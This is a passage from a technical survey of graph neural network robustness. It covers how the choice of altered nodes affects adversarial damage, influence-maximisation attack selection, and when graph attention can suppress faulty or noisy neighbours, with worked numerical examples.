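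High-degree papers did more damage than random ones in every column. The seven-layer JKNetConcat also lost far more accuracy than the two-layer GCN. If Cora's test papers are typical of the whole network, each randomly chosen paper caused about 17 extra errors in JKNetConcat and about 4 in the GCN. This is probably largely because errors can travel up to seven hops in JKNetConcat and only two in the GCN, but the two models also differ in design.

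The study never altered the biggest hubs, so these figures do not show what happens when they fail. There are signs that they would do more harm. Altering high-degree papers left the GCN on Cora at 78.2% accuracy when the researchers excluded the top 10% of papers by degree, and at 80.7% when they excluded the top 30%. The larger exclusion also left fewer well-connected papers for random selection, which then did slightly less damage, leaving accuracy at 82.6% instead of 81.3%. Extending that trend to the hubs themselves is a guess, especially since fixed weights can shrink a hub's effect on each neighbour.

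Citation networks have sparse word features, and the feature change in this test relied on gradients from trained models. Ma and colleagues so also built two artificial graphs of 3,000 nodes with ten dense features each, and assumed only that an attacker knows a couple of the important features. On the first graph, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 79.3% when the attack changed random nodes and to 77.9% when it changed high-degree ones. On the second, it fell from 85.2% to 82.4% and 77.4%. Even without gradients, changing high-degree nodes lowered accuracy more than changing random ones, by 1.4 points on the first graph and 5.0 on the second.

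### Why influential nodes can cause fewer errors

In the deep model on Cora, the papers with the highest PageRank surprisingly did less damage than random ones, leaving accuracy at 71.6% compared with 68.8% for random papers. The papers with the highest total influence did hardly more damage than the high-PageRank ones. With the top 30% barred, the gap between high-PageRank and random papers widened, with accuracy at 79.6% and 70.7% respectively. On PubMed with the top 10% barred, however, the high-PageRank papers did more damage than random ones.

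One cause is that influential nodes often affect the same receivers. In the earlier example, where an alarm goes off above 35°C, the stuck hub causes false alarms at *h*, *a*, *b* and *c*. A second fault of the same size at *a* raises their averages further, but *d* and *e* stay below 35°C, so no new false alarms occur. If *a* had been the only faulty thermometer, it would have set off its own alarm. The second fault therefore has a smaller effect after the first, which Ma and colleagues call a diminishing return.

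The loss does not reflect this overlap, because it rises when an already wrong prediction moves further from the correct class, even though this adds no error. Choosing nodes by a measure that predicts the loss well can therefore still turn up nodes whose failure causes few errors.

Overlap is probably only part of the explanation. Total influence adds up a node's shares of its receivers' input, regardless of how those shares are distributed. A node that supplies half the input of four receivers has the same total as one that supplies a tenth of the input of 20 receivers. If a tenth is enough to flip a prediction, the first node causes four errors and the second causes 20. With the hubs barred, the highest totals can belong to nodes at the centre of small clusters, whose neighbours have few other edges. A random node in a denser part of the graph would then reach more papers through seven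 layers, though it would supply a smaller share of each paper's input.

To reduce the overlap, the researchers selected influential papers that were not direct neighbours and ignored receivers that earlier choices already affected strongly. This lowered JKNetConcat's accuracy on Cora to 52.7%, 16.1 points lower than when papers were chosen at random. For the two-layer GCN on Cora, it did no more damage than choosing papers by degree. In a test on CiteSeer with increasingly strong changes, the spread-out papers raised the GCN's loss the least but caused the most errors.

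### A threshold for each receiver

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, replaced the informal argument about overlap with a condition for each receiver. If $S$ is the set of faulty nodes and all have the same error, node $j$ is misclassified when

$$\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji} > \theta_j.$$

The left side is the share of $j$'s input that comes from faulty nodes. The threshold $\theta_j$ is the node's margin divided by the amount the error would reduce that margin if it arrived undiluted. Thermometer *a* has a normal average of 19.6, which is 15.4 degrees short of an alarm, so its threshold for a 50-degree error is 15.4/50, or 0.31. The hub's share of *a*'s input is 0.35, so an error of that size at the hub triggers an alarm at *a*. It doesn't trigger one at *d*, where the threshold is 0.30 and the hub's share is 0.18.

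The condition uses the same averaged treatment of ReLU as total influence, so it is an approximation for a real network. Its form matches influence maximisation, a problem from the study of social networks. The aim in that problem is to choose a few people to adopt a product so that as many others as possible follow, assuming each person adopts once enough of their contacts have.

The condition also shows that returns do not always diminish. A 50-degree error at *e* alone sets off only *e*'s own alarm. If the hub is already faulty, the same error at *e* sets off two new alarms, because the combined share at *d* rises to 0.46. Ma and colleagues proved that returns diminish on average if, among positive thresholds, low ones are more common than high ones. To check whether low ones are more common, they trained a GCN on Cora 1,000 times and plotted the thresholds of individual papers. Most of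 the plots showed this pattern.

An outsider does not know the thresholds, so the researchers assumed a simple distribution for them. In one version, a receiver's exposure counts only up to a cap, set at 0.01 in all experiments. A paper that gets 1% of its input from altered papers then counts as much as one that gets half. Without the cap, the formula reduces to total influence. Total influence is a reasonable guide when errors are weak, but when they are strong, the number of nodes an error reaches matters more. In the thermometer graph, *a* and *e* have almost equal total influence, but an error at *a* reaches five nodes and one at *e* reaches only three.

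The practical improvement over the 2020 method was modest. In the new tests, again with roughly the top 10% barred from selection, choosing papers at random lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 85.5% to 77.6%. Choosing high-degree papers lowered it to 73.4%, the older spread-out selection to 70.0%, and the new selection to 68.8%. Across the three models tested, the new selection lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points more than the old one on PubMed, but by at most 0.6 points more on CiteSeer. In a drawing of a small artificial graph with four communities, the more damaging selections were spread more evenly across the communities.

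This second study also compares models more fairly, because it applied the same change to every model on a given dataset and built that change from separately trained GCNs. GAT still lost more accuracy than the GCN. Changing randomly chosen papers in Cora cut GAT's accuracy from 87.7% to 71.5%, a fall of 16.2 points, compared with 7.9 for the GCN. Attention evidently did not exclude the faulty nodes, even though the change was not designed to exploit it.

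### The worst neighbour for one target

A hub can do the most damage to a network overall while doing little to any one neighbour. In the thermometer graph, *d* has edges to *h* and *e*. With two layers of plain averaging, *h* supplies 18% of *d*'s input and *e* supplies 28%, so *d* is more vulnerable to a failure at *e*, even though *e* has fewer connections than *h*.

Finkelshtein and colleagues tested this idea in their single-node study. They altered either a random node within reach of the target or the target's neighbour with the fewest neighbours of its own. Choosing that neighbour instead of a random node lowered the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 61.2% on Cora, from 47.7% to 34.5% on CiteSeer and from 74.3% to 66.0% on PubMed. On all three networks, it also did more damage than choosing the node with the largest gradient, which requires access to a trained model. The researchers suggest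 that the gradient rule does worse because a single gradient step poorly predicts the effect of a change built up over many steps.

The reason is Kipf and Welling's weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. For a given target $j$, only the neighbour's degree $d_i$ varies, so neighbours with lower degrees get larger weights. If the target has degree 5, a neighbour of degree 2 gets a weight of 0.32, while a hub of degree 100 gets 0.04.

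A second layer widens the gap. If the two nodes have no neighbours in common, the error can stay at the sender and then cross, or cross and then stay at the target, so the combined weight is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\left(\frac{1}{d_i} + \frac{1}{d_j}\right).$$

This gives 0.22 for the neighbour of degree 2 and about 0.01 for the hub. The hub's figure is lower because the hub averages its error with the readings of 99 other nodes before it sends anything in the second layer. The effect persists under plain averaging for the same reason, with two-layer shares of 0.14 for the neighbour and 0.04 for the hub.

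The experiment probably overstates how much having few neighbours matters. The rule always picks a direct neighbour, but the random node was often two hops away, so any error from it arrived weaker. A comparison with a random direct neighbour would separate the effect of distance from the effect of having few neighbours. GraphSAGE, which usually takes a plain mean of the neighbours, fell at least as much, from 70.7% to 57.5% on Cora, so the square-root weight cannot be the only cause.

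### What position leaves out

Centrality measures ignore what a trained model has learned, which can matter more than a node's position. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) altered atoms in the input to models that classify whole molecules, in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*. On NCI1, a collection of 4,110 compounds with about 30 atoms each, a GCN lost 16.1 points of accuracy when the altered atoms were chosen at random, 17.3 when they were chosen by highest degree, 19.0 by highest PageRank and 15.7 by highest betweenness.

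Differences this small make sense for molecules, because the readout adds up the outputs of all atoms, so every atom affects the prediction directly. Atoms also differ little in degree. In MUTAG, another collection, the high-degree atoms averaged 3.0 neighbours and the random ones 2.2. The choice of atoms did matter on COX2, where the loss was 17.3 points for random atoms and 25.5 for those with the highest PageRank.

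Choosing atoms by their contribution to the trained model's prediction did far more harm than choosing them by centrality, with a loss of 33.6 points on NCI1 and 52.7 on COX2. Part of the difference may come from extra attempts, because the method tries several rankings of the atoms until one produces an error. Even so, the result suggests that centrality scores don't reliably predict harm.

Another way to take the trained model into account is to remove a node and measure how the predictions for the other nodes change. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a node's influence this way but estimates it from gradients and the node's degree, because repeating the calculation for every node is slow. Removing a node differs from a fault, however, because it also removes the node's edges.

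### Recent tests of hub failure

A direct test would give the most central nodes random or missing features, leave their edges intact, and measure prediction accuracy on the other nodes. Tests from 2025 and 2026 come close, but don't do exactly this.

In *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) selected nodes at random or with a preference for high betweenness and deleted those nodes' edges, but they added feature noise to all nodes. Guo and colleagues also added feature noise to all nodes. *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?* reports results for randomised features at randomly selected nodes. None of these results separate the effect of a faulty hub from that of a faulty peripheral node.

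Serrano and colleagues define a pattern of missing features in which the chance that a value is missing depends on the node's degree. This pattern could represent hubs that send no features, but in their experiments they measure how accurately software reconstructs the missing values. They point out that a classifier may tolerate many missing values, so a large reconstruction error does not necessarily lead to many wrong predictions.

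The clearest recent evidence that position matters comes from *When Missingness Follows the Graph* (Chialà, Ferrini and colleagues, 2026), which compared removing feature values at random with removing the same number from a connected region that grew outwards from one node. It tested three methods that fill gaps with values from nearby nodes, on a graph of 555 nodes with 15 measurements each. The average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.754 for scattered gaps and 0.725 for the connected region.

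Missing values do more harm when the affected nodes are close together, whereas the two studies by Ma and colleagues found that wrong values do more harm when the altered nodes are far apart. Wrong values that are spread out reach more receivers. When missing values are spread out, the software can usually fill each gap from intact neighbours, but a node surrounded by other nodes with missing values has none. A hub with a missing feature may be less dangerous than a hub that sends a wrong one, because it has many neighbours from which the software can fill the gap.

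## How can attention shut out an unreliable neighbour?

A GCN gives a neighbour the same weight whether its feature is right or wrong, but graph attention can give a faulty neighbour less weight. A small calculation shows how far that weight must fall for the prediction to be correct.

### Five messages, one of them wrong

Suppose a node combines five messages, each a single number whose sign gives the class. Four of them, including the node's own, are correct and equal 1. The fifth comes from a faulty neighbour and equals −9. The plain average is −1, so one bad message puts the node in the wrong class.

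Now suppose an attention layer gives the healthy messages equal scores and the faulty one a score lower by $D$. The faulty message's weight $w$ and the node's output are then

$$w = \frac{e^{-D}}{4 + e^{-D}}, \qquad \text{output} = (1-w)\cdot 1 + w\cdot(-9) = 1 - 10w.$$

| Score of the faulty message | Its weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 above the others | 0.83 | −7.3 |
| Equal to the others | 0.20 | −1.0 |
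| 0.81 below | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| 1 below | 0.084 | 0.16 |
| 2 below | 0.033 | 0.67 |
| 3 below | 0.012 | 0.88 |

The result has the correct sign once the gap $D$ exceeds 0.81, and a gap of 3 removes most of the damage. If a gap of 3 favours the unreliable neighbour instead, the result is −7.3, far worse than the plain average.

With $k$ healthy messages of 1 and a faulty message of $-M$, the weighted average stays positive if the score gap $D$ exceeds $\ln(M/k)$. The required gap therefore grows slowly with the error. With four healthy messages, a faulty message of −99 requires a gap of 3.2, and one of −999 requires 5.5. The gap must be larger when there are fewer healthy messages, and a node with only its own message to set against the −9 needs a gap of 2.2. But softmax weights never reach zero, so a large enough error flips the sign at any fixed gap.

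Attention isolates a faulty neighbour only if the fault shows in the features used to compute the attention score, and training has produced a score that falls when such a fault appears. The score must also fall fast enough to offset the size of the error.

### Which faults can lower the score?

Some faults are hard to detect. For example, shuffling the entries of a paper's word vector leaves the number of listed words unchanged, so only the unusual combination of words could reveal the fault.

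The form of the score also limits which faults attention can block. GAT adds a receiver term to a sender term and applies LeakyReLU to the sum. The sender term is a fixed linear function of the sender's feature, so if each node has a single reading, the score can only rise or only fall as the sender's reading increases. A first layer that gives −9 a low score must then give +11 a high one. A second head could work in the opposite direction, but each head would then let through the fault that the other blocks.

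The receiver also affects how strongly GAT separates its neighbours. LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, so if a receiver's own term makes all five sums negative, a gap of 3 shrinks to 0.6. That is below 0.81, and the output in the example becomes −0.21. Another receiver with the same neighbours might be safe because its own term is different.

In GAT, a receiver cannot change the order in which attention ranks its neighbours. Brody and colleagues showed this with a matching task in which each receiver had to pick out the one sender with the same letter. GAT with one head could not fit even the training data, whereas GATv2 solved the task with 100 different letters. They recommend GATv2 where different nodes need different rankings, and consider GAT sufficient where one ranking suits every node.

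By that criterion, GAT is well suited to handling a broken sensor, because the sensor's message is bad for every receiver and belongs at the bottom of every ranking, including the faulty node's own. If all five nodes in the example are neighbours of one another and each gives the −9 a score 3 below the rest, the faulty node also ends at 0.88, because its own reading gets almost no weight. But a fault may instead raise the node's score for every receiver.

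GATv2 can compare the two features directly. In their 2026 work on gating and temperature, Ma and colleagues show that one possible GATv2 score is

$$s_{ij} = -\sum_{\ell} \lambda_\ell\, |x_{i\ell} - x_{j\ell}|,$$

where $\ell$ runs over the entries of the feature and each $\lambda_\ell$ is a positive number. This works because $\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(t) + \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(-t)$ is a multiple of $|t|$, so two units with opposite signs can measure a distance. A neighbour's score then falls in proportion to how far its feature is from the receiver's, in either direction.

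With $\lambda = 0.3$, a faulty message of −9 is 10 away from the healthy ones, so its score is 3 lower and the output is 0.88. A faulty message of +11 has the same score gap, and the output is 1.12. The most harmful error is about 3.6, which shifts the output by 0.28. Beyond that, larger errors do less harm, and an error of 100 has almost no effect, because the score gap grows in proportion to the error while the gap needed to offset it grows only with the error's logarithm.

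### What gets through anyway

A distance score protects the neighbours of a faulty node but not the node itself. When the node with −9 is the receiver, its own message is at distance 0 and the messages from its healthy neighbours are all at distance 10. Its own message therefore gets a weight of 0.83, and its updated value is −7.3, whereas a plain average would give −1.

That matters in the next layer, where the faulty node sends another message. If all five nodes are neighbours and the second layer uses the same score, the healthy nodes fall from 0.88 to 0.71.

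The error can also reach a node through a healthy neighbour. Suppose that neighbour combines only its own message with the faulty node's −9. With a score gap of 3, it ends the first layer at 0.53. It then passes this value to a node that has no edge to the faulty one and still has a value of 1. The distance between them is 0.47, which lowers the score by only 0.14, so the contaminated message gets nearly as much weight as a clean one. The error is harder to tell from ordinary variation because the first layer has diluted it.

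A sharper softmax would give less weight to an unreliable neighbour with a low score. Ma and colleagues divide all scores in a layer by a learned number called the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles every gap between scores. It also makes the layer react more strongly to ordinary noise, which is a drawback when every feature is noisy.

### When can attention tell neighbours apart?

*Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) works out when attention can separate useful neighbours from misleading ones in the contextual stochastic block model. Each feature is now a vector, so the class means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ are vectors, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in every direction. No node is broken in this setting, and the misleading neighbours are nodes of the other class.

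Their proof turns each edge into a point in the plane. Projecting the features onto the line through the two class means gives one number for the receiver, $a$, and one for the sender, $b$. Same-class edges cluster around two points where $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, and cross-class edges around two points where the signs differ. The four clusters sit at the corners of a square, with matching types at opposite corners. No single straight line can separate the types, which is known as the XOR problem, and GAT's score amounts to a single line. Fountoulakis and colleagues therefore use a score with a hidden layer, which works out as a multiple of

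$$|a+b| - |a-b|.$$

This is positive when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and negative when they differ.

The score has the correct sign on every edge, with probability approaching one, if $\|\mu\|$ grows faster than $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. This threshold comes from the largest of the $n$ Gaussian errors, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, or about four standard deviations for a graph the size of Cora. If the class means are further than that from the midpoint, no node falls on the wrong side. In a homophilous graph, a node's same-class neighbours then share almost all the weight equally, cross-class neighbours get almost none, and the layer classifies every node correctly.

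Fountoulakis and colleagues also prove that when the features are this clear, a linear classifier that ignores the graph gets every node right. This makes the guarantee less useful than it looks, because attention reliably picks out good neighbours only when no node needs them to be classified correctly. An isolated faulty node would need its neighbours, and they would need protection from its features, but the model contains no such node.

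When features are less distinct, even the best possible rule for judging an edge from the features of its two nodes makes mistakes. When $\|\mu\| = \sigma$ and most edges join nodes of the same class, the theorem guarantees that this rule misjudges at least 5% of cross-class edges. The bound is loose, because the rule goes wrong whenever exactly one of the two features falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, which happens on about 27% of these edges.

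If $\|\mu\|$ is at most a constant multiple of $\sigma$ and the attention parameters are bounded, GAT's weights stay close to those of a plain average. Nearly every node then gives at least 90% of its neighbours in each class a weight within a constant factor of uniform. That factor can still make a sizeable difference in a neighbourhood of five. The theorem also assumes degrees that grow with the graph, so it gives little information about any one node in a sparse network like Cora.

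Better weights would not remove the noise in the messages. Fountoulakis and colleagues also consider an ideal layer that identifies cross-class edges without using the features. Its weights stop structure noise from harming classification, but the layer still misclassifies some nodes if the features are noisy enough.

In experiments on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network, the researchers used the true labels to move the class means closer together or further apart. When the means were far apart, same-class neighbours got much larger average weights than cross-class ones. When the means were close together, the weights were almost uniform. But the researchers set the attention parameters by hand from the theory, so the results show what a suitable score can do but not whether training would find it.

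### A good score for classes can be a poor one for faults

The expression $|a+b| - |a-b|$ equals twice the smaller of $|a|$ and $|b|$, taken as positive if $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and negative if their signs differ. The receiver's own feature therefore limits how low a neighbour's score can go. The table shows this score for the five-message example, using the scale from the experiments and a LeakyReLU slope of 0.2. A neighbour with the wrong sign then scores at most 3.2 below the healthy ones, however large its error.

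| Faulty message | Plain average | Class-agreement score | Distance score, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| −9 | −1.0 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| −99 | −19 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| −199 | −39 | −1.02 | 1.00 |
| +11 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.12 |

The class-agreement score handles moderate errors well but fails at a value of −99. It also gives full weight to +11, which is harmless when the prediction depends only on the sign but would badly distort a temperature estimate. Gaussian features rarely take such extreme values, so a score can be ideal in the theorem's Gaussian setting and still protect poorly against a broken sensor.

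### What training can reach

In principle, attention can ignore the graph. Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that if their attention score is scaled up far enough, every node's output takes the sign of its own feature. Attention then does at least as well as the best linear classifier that doesn't use the graph, regardless of the edges. This would protect a healthy node from any unreliable neighbour, but the node would lose the benefit of averaging, and a faulty node would get no help from its neighbours.

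Trained models have trouble ignoring a neighbour completely. In *GATE*, Mustafa and Burkholz (2024) built a task in which each node's own feature already gave its class and its neighbours were random. The best solution was to ignore all neighbours, but GATv2 still mixed them in. Driving a neighbour's weight close to zero takes large attention parameters, and gradient descent keeps these from growing freely. For each unit in a layer, it roughly preserves a balance between the squared sizes of the attention parameters and those of the weight matrices before and after them.

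A second obstacle arises when two neighbouring nodes should each give the other little weight, because a parameter that lowers the weight in one direction tends to raise it in the other. Mustafa and Burkholz address this by giving a node's own message separate attention parameters, which makes it easier to lower the weights of all its neighbours together.

The result does not mean that GATv2 must fail to shut out one bad neighbour, because that is a smaller task than shutting out all of them. The resistance to large parameters should still matter, though, when the required gap is large. Protection also depends on the training data. If every neighbour was healthy and useful during training, training never pushed the model to give a broken one a low score, so any protection against a fault that first appears at test time is a by-product of something else the model learned.

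### Evidence from false edges

Brody and colleagues tested how attention handles false edges in two large graphs, ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-mag (1.9 million nodes). They added increasing numbers of random edges between unconnected nodes and trained each model on the altered graphs. Every model lost accuracy, but GAT's fell more steeply than GATv2's, though the two were within half a point of each other on the unaltered graphs. A third type of attention, which scores a pair of nodes by the dot product of their transformed features, also lost less accuracy than GAT.

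"How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?" hypothesises that GATv2 can tell false edges from real ones because it compares sender and receiver, whereas GAT scores them separately. This is plausible, but the paper reports accuracy, not the attention weights on the false edges.

The experiment is relevant to faulty nodes because a faulty node makes all its edges misleading. Whether the edge or the feature is wrong, giving the message less weight helps the receiving node, and the attention layer lowers that weight in the same way.

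False edges are an imperfect comparison for faulty nodes because attention scores depend on the nodes' features. On a false edge both features are correct, so a mismatch between them is evidence that the edge is wrong. A faulty node's broken feature enters the score as well as the message, and can lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged. A false edge also carries an ordinary message from a healthy node, which is never as extreme as a broken sensor's can be. The false edges were also present during training.

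GATv2's advantage with false edges may not carry over to broken sensors either. Detecting a false edge requires comparing the two nodes it joins, because the edge is wrong only for that pair. A broken sensor is unreliable for all its neighbours, so a single ranking that puts it last would be enough to contain it.

Using different information to select neighbours and to average their features can loosen the link between the fault and the score. *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (2026), which studies noisy features in graphs with random false edges, selects neighbours with one part of the feature vector and averages another part. A layer that used the same noisy numbers for both would favour neighbours whose errors happen to resemble the receiver's, and those errors would not cancel. For a faulty node, the split helps only if the fault shows in the part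 used for selection.

The attention score can also be computed from data other than the node features. *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (Fountoulakis, He and colleagues, 2022) analyses attention weights computed from separate data about each edge. If these data clearly distinguish same-class from cross-class edges, attention classifies nodes perfectly under weaker conditions than graph convolution requires. If the edge data are noisy, at least 90% of the weights at nearly every node are within a constant factor of uniform, and the advantage disappears. In a sensor network, a maintenance record could be used in a similar way, since a stuck thermometer does not alter it.

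### Attention weights on faulty neighbours

The most direct test would be to corrupt the features of a few nodes and compare how much weight their neighbours give them before and after. The results would need some care to interpret, because a neighbour's attention weight is not the same as the output's sensitivity to a small change in that neighbour. *Federated Learning of Nonlinear Temporal Dynamics with Graph Attention-based Cross-Client Interpretability* (Tursucular and Mohamed, 2026) derives how the two are related in a GAT that models how the parts of an industrial system affect one another.

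A message's attention weight can differ considerably from the output's sensitivity to that message. In the five-message example with the distance score, the faulty message has a weight of 0.012. Lowering its value slightly below −9 *raises* the output by about 0.024 per unit, because the drop in its weight affects the output more than the larger error does. A low weight is good evidence that a message contributes little at its present value, but it does not show how the output would respond if the fault changed.

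Lapenna and De Bacco (2025) tested corrupted features in *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks*. When they shuffled the features of at least half of the nodes, GAT's predictions of missing edges worsened more overall than those of two graph autoencoders, which use no attention. The effect was especially pronounced in two biological networks with only 50 and 9 features per node. They suggest that noisy features produce misleading attention scores, but they did not measure the attention weights.

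Engineers already use attention in sensor networks. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) models a chemical plant as a graph in which every sensor is connected to every other, and uses GATv2 to avoid GAT's fixed ranking of neighbours. A faulty sensor's readings can spread to all the others in one layer, so their effect depends heavily on the learned attention weights.

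## Does attention still help when most features are noisy?

If every feature is noisy, the noise enters the attention weights as well as the messages, and a plain average can then give better predictions than attention. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma et al., ICML 2025) gives the most detailed theory of this problem.

### A score with one adjustable number

The theory uses the two-class contextual stochastic block model with one numeric feature per node. As before, same-class edges are more likely than cross-class edges ($p > q$), feature noise is $\sigma/\mu$, and structure noise is $(p+q)/(p-q)$.

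Ma and colleagues replace the learned attention score with a fixed rule. A neighbour scores $t$, which they call the attention intensity, if its feature has the same sign as the receiver's, and $-t$ if the signs differ. After the softmax, a neighbour with the same sign has $e^{2t}$ times the weight of one with the opposite sign. At $t = 0$ the layer takes a plain average, and at $t = 1$ the ratio is 7.4. The average excludes the receiver's own feature, so that feature affects the output only through the scores.

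This rule simplifies the class-agreement score that Fountoulakis and colleagues proposed. It has the same guarantee, that one layer classifies every node correctly if $\mu/\sigma$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. The proofs assume that the number of neighbours per node grows at least as fast as $\log^2 n$. For a graph the size of Cora, $\log^2 n$ is about 62, but the average paper in Cora has 3.9 neighbours. The theorems therefore describe much denser graphs than the usual citation networks.

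### Clean features and misleading edges

When the features are very clean, nearly all same-class neighbours have the receiver's sign and nearly all others have the opposite sign. The attention layer then keeps this share of the original class signal $\mu$:

$$\frac{p e^{t} - q e^{-t}}{p e^{t} + q e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose $p:q$ is 3:2, so that three in five neighbours belong to the receiver's class. A plain average keeps only 0.20 of the signal because the contributions from same-class and other-class neighbours largely cancel. Attention at $t = 1$ keeps 0.83.

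The share of signal kept is only half of the comparison, because uneven weights also average out less noise. The ratio of signal to noise, $\mu/\sigma$, takes account of both. For a node with $d$ neighbours, one layer multiplies this ratio by

$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{p e^{t} - q e^{-t}}{\sqrt{(p+q)\,(p e^{2t} + q e^{-2t})}}.$$

This is the paper's formula up to a constant factor. The noise term printed in its Corollary 1 does not depend on $t$, but the noise term in the proof and in the formula for the ratio does.

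| Attention intensity $t$ | Share of class signal kept | Change in $\mu/\sigma$ with 25 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | × 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | × 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.83 | × 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.98 | × 3.8 |

With 25 neighbours, a plain average doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio, because it reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor. With strong attention, the improvement approaches a factor of 3.9, the square root of 15, which is what averaging only the 15 same-class neighbours would give.

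The researchers tested this case on random graphs of 3,000 nodes with feature noise of 0.18 and structure noise of 5, 9 and 41. Accuracy rose with $t$ in four-layer networks, and the gain was larger when structure noise was higher. But at this level of feature noise, fewer than one in 100 million nodes has a feature with the wrong sign. A classifier that ignored the graph would have made almost no mistakes, so attention only undid damage caused by the averaging.

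Attention also slows over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all nodes' features alike. In the 3:2 example, four layers of plain averaging leave 0.16% of the gap between the classes, while four layers with $t = 1$ leave nearly half. Ma and colleagues prove that attention prevents over-smoothing when the features are very clean and $t$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. In a 100-layer test, the spread of the features shrank exponentially at low $t$ but only about linearly at high $t$. A smaller spread does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, because averaging shrinks the noise too.

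### Why noise on every node makes attention worse

In the opposite case, $\sigma$ is much larger than $\mu$, and the signs of the features say little about class. For bounded $t$, the variance of a node's output is then of the order of

$$\Big( (e^{t} - e^{-t})^2 + \frac{1}{n(p+q)} \Big)\,\sigma^2 .$$

The second term shrinks as nodes gain neighbours, as in any average, but the first term does not, and it is zero only at $t = 0$.

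The first term comes from the receiver's own error. If the features are almost pure noise, about half of the neighbours are positive, with an average of $0.8\sigma$, and the other half are negative, with an average of $-0.8\sigma$. A plain average cancels the two halves. An attention layer gives more weight to whichever half matches the receiver's sign, so its output is close to

$$\pm\, 0.8\,\sigma\,\frac{e^{t} - e^{-t}}{e^{t} + e^{-t}},$$

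with the sign of the receiver's own feature. At $t = 1$ this is about $0.6\sigma$, whether the node has 25 neighbours or 25,000. More neighbours cannot help, because the same error in the receiver's feature affects all of their weights.

The second experiment on random graphs used structure noise of 2 and feature noise of 1, 2 and 5. Nodes had about 256 neighbours on average, three quarters of them from their own class. Accuracy in three-layer networks fell as $t$ rose. The formulas suggest the size of the effect for a single layer. With feature noise of 5, a node's own feature gives the right class 58% of the time. A plain average over 256 neighbours raises this to about 94.5%, but attention with $t = 1$ leaves it at 58%, because the output nearly always has the same sign as the node's own feature.

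### What the theorem does not settle

Ma and colleagues summarise their result as a rule that attention helps when structure noise exceeds feature noise, and plain convolution is better when feature noise dominates. Their proofs cover only the extremes. Attention helps when structure noise grows without limit and feature noise shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, but not when structure noise stays bounded and feature noise grows without limit. For bounded structure noise and moderately low feature noise, they conjecture that attention may have some effect at a smaller $t$.

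Comparing structure noise with feature noise can favour the wrong method for a particular graph. Suppose a node has 60 neighbours from its own class and 40 from the other, and $\sigma$ equals $\mu$. Structure noise is 5 and feature noise is 1, so the rule favours attention. But a plain average classifies the node correctly about 98% of the time, compared with 84% for attention at $t = 1$, which again repeats the sign of the node's own feature.

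The model is also limited because it gives each node only one feature number. *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* describes a case where attention does better than plain averaging even though every node's features are noisy. The task is to predict a number for each node in a graph that contains random false edges. A purpose-built, two-layer attention scheme estimates the true features closely enough to recover the correct regression coefficient as the graph grows, and it has a lower prediction error than aggregation without attention. Attention can help here by giving the false edges less weight. Longer feature vectors probably help too, since comparing two nodes across many noisy entries can be more reliable than comparing one noisy number from each.

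### Averaging first and attending later

One way to protect attention weights from noisy features is to reduce the noise before computing the weights. Ma and colleagues propose a hybrid network that takes plain averages in its first layers and uses attention in its last. They prove that such a network can classify every node correctly when $\mu/\sigma$ grows faster than $\sqrt{\log n}/\sqrt[3]{n}$, provided that structure noise is bounded. For 3,000 nodes, this expression is about 0.2, compared with about 2.8 for the single-layer condition, $\sqrt{\log n}$. Neither number is an exact threshold, but the gap shows roughly how much noisier the features can be with the hybrid network.

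In the proof, the improvement comes from the averaging. The first layers raise $\mu/\sigma$ above $\sqrt{\log n}$, at which point the sign of each averaged feature already gives the right class. The final attention layer does no harm, but the guarantee would hold without it.

In an experiment, however, a hybrid of plain averaging and attention did better than plain averaging alone. Of the four-layer networks used to classify 3,000 nodes, one used plain averaging, one used attention with $t = 5$ in every layer, and the hybrid used $t$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 5 in successive layers. The hybrid was the most accurate, especially when the features were noisy, and reached perfect accuracy at a $\mu/\sigma$ of about 0.4. The paper's printed edge settings for this test make cross-class edges twice as likely as same-class edges, which contradicts its own assumption, so they may be a misprint.

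On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the features and compared a two-layer GCN, a two-layer GAT and a mixed network with a convolution layer followed by an attention layer. GAT did better than the GCN at low noise but fell behind as the noise increased. The mixed network stayed accurate at all noise levels. These results agree with the theory, although the paper shows them only as curves.

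Results on the larger citation network ogbn-arxiv fit the prediction less well. The researchers brought the class means closer together and compared a GCN with GATv2 and two hybrids. Under strong feature noise and weak structure noise, GATv2 should have done worse than the GCN, but it did about as well. Its attention weights at the nine nodes with the most neighbours were nearly uniform, so training had turned the attention layer into something close to a plain average. Under strong structure noise and weak feature noise, the weights differed widely between neighbours.

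Learned attention can therefore avoid the damage the theory predicts for a fixed score. The researchers attribute this to GATv2 having a greater learning capacity than GAT, but ogbn-arxiv also has many more labelled papers than the other three networks, which may make it easier to learn when to ignore the features. The adjustment also depends on training the model with the noise present.

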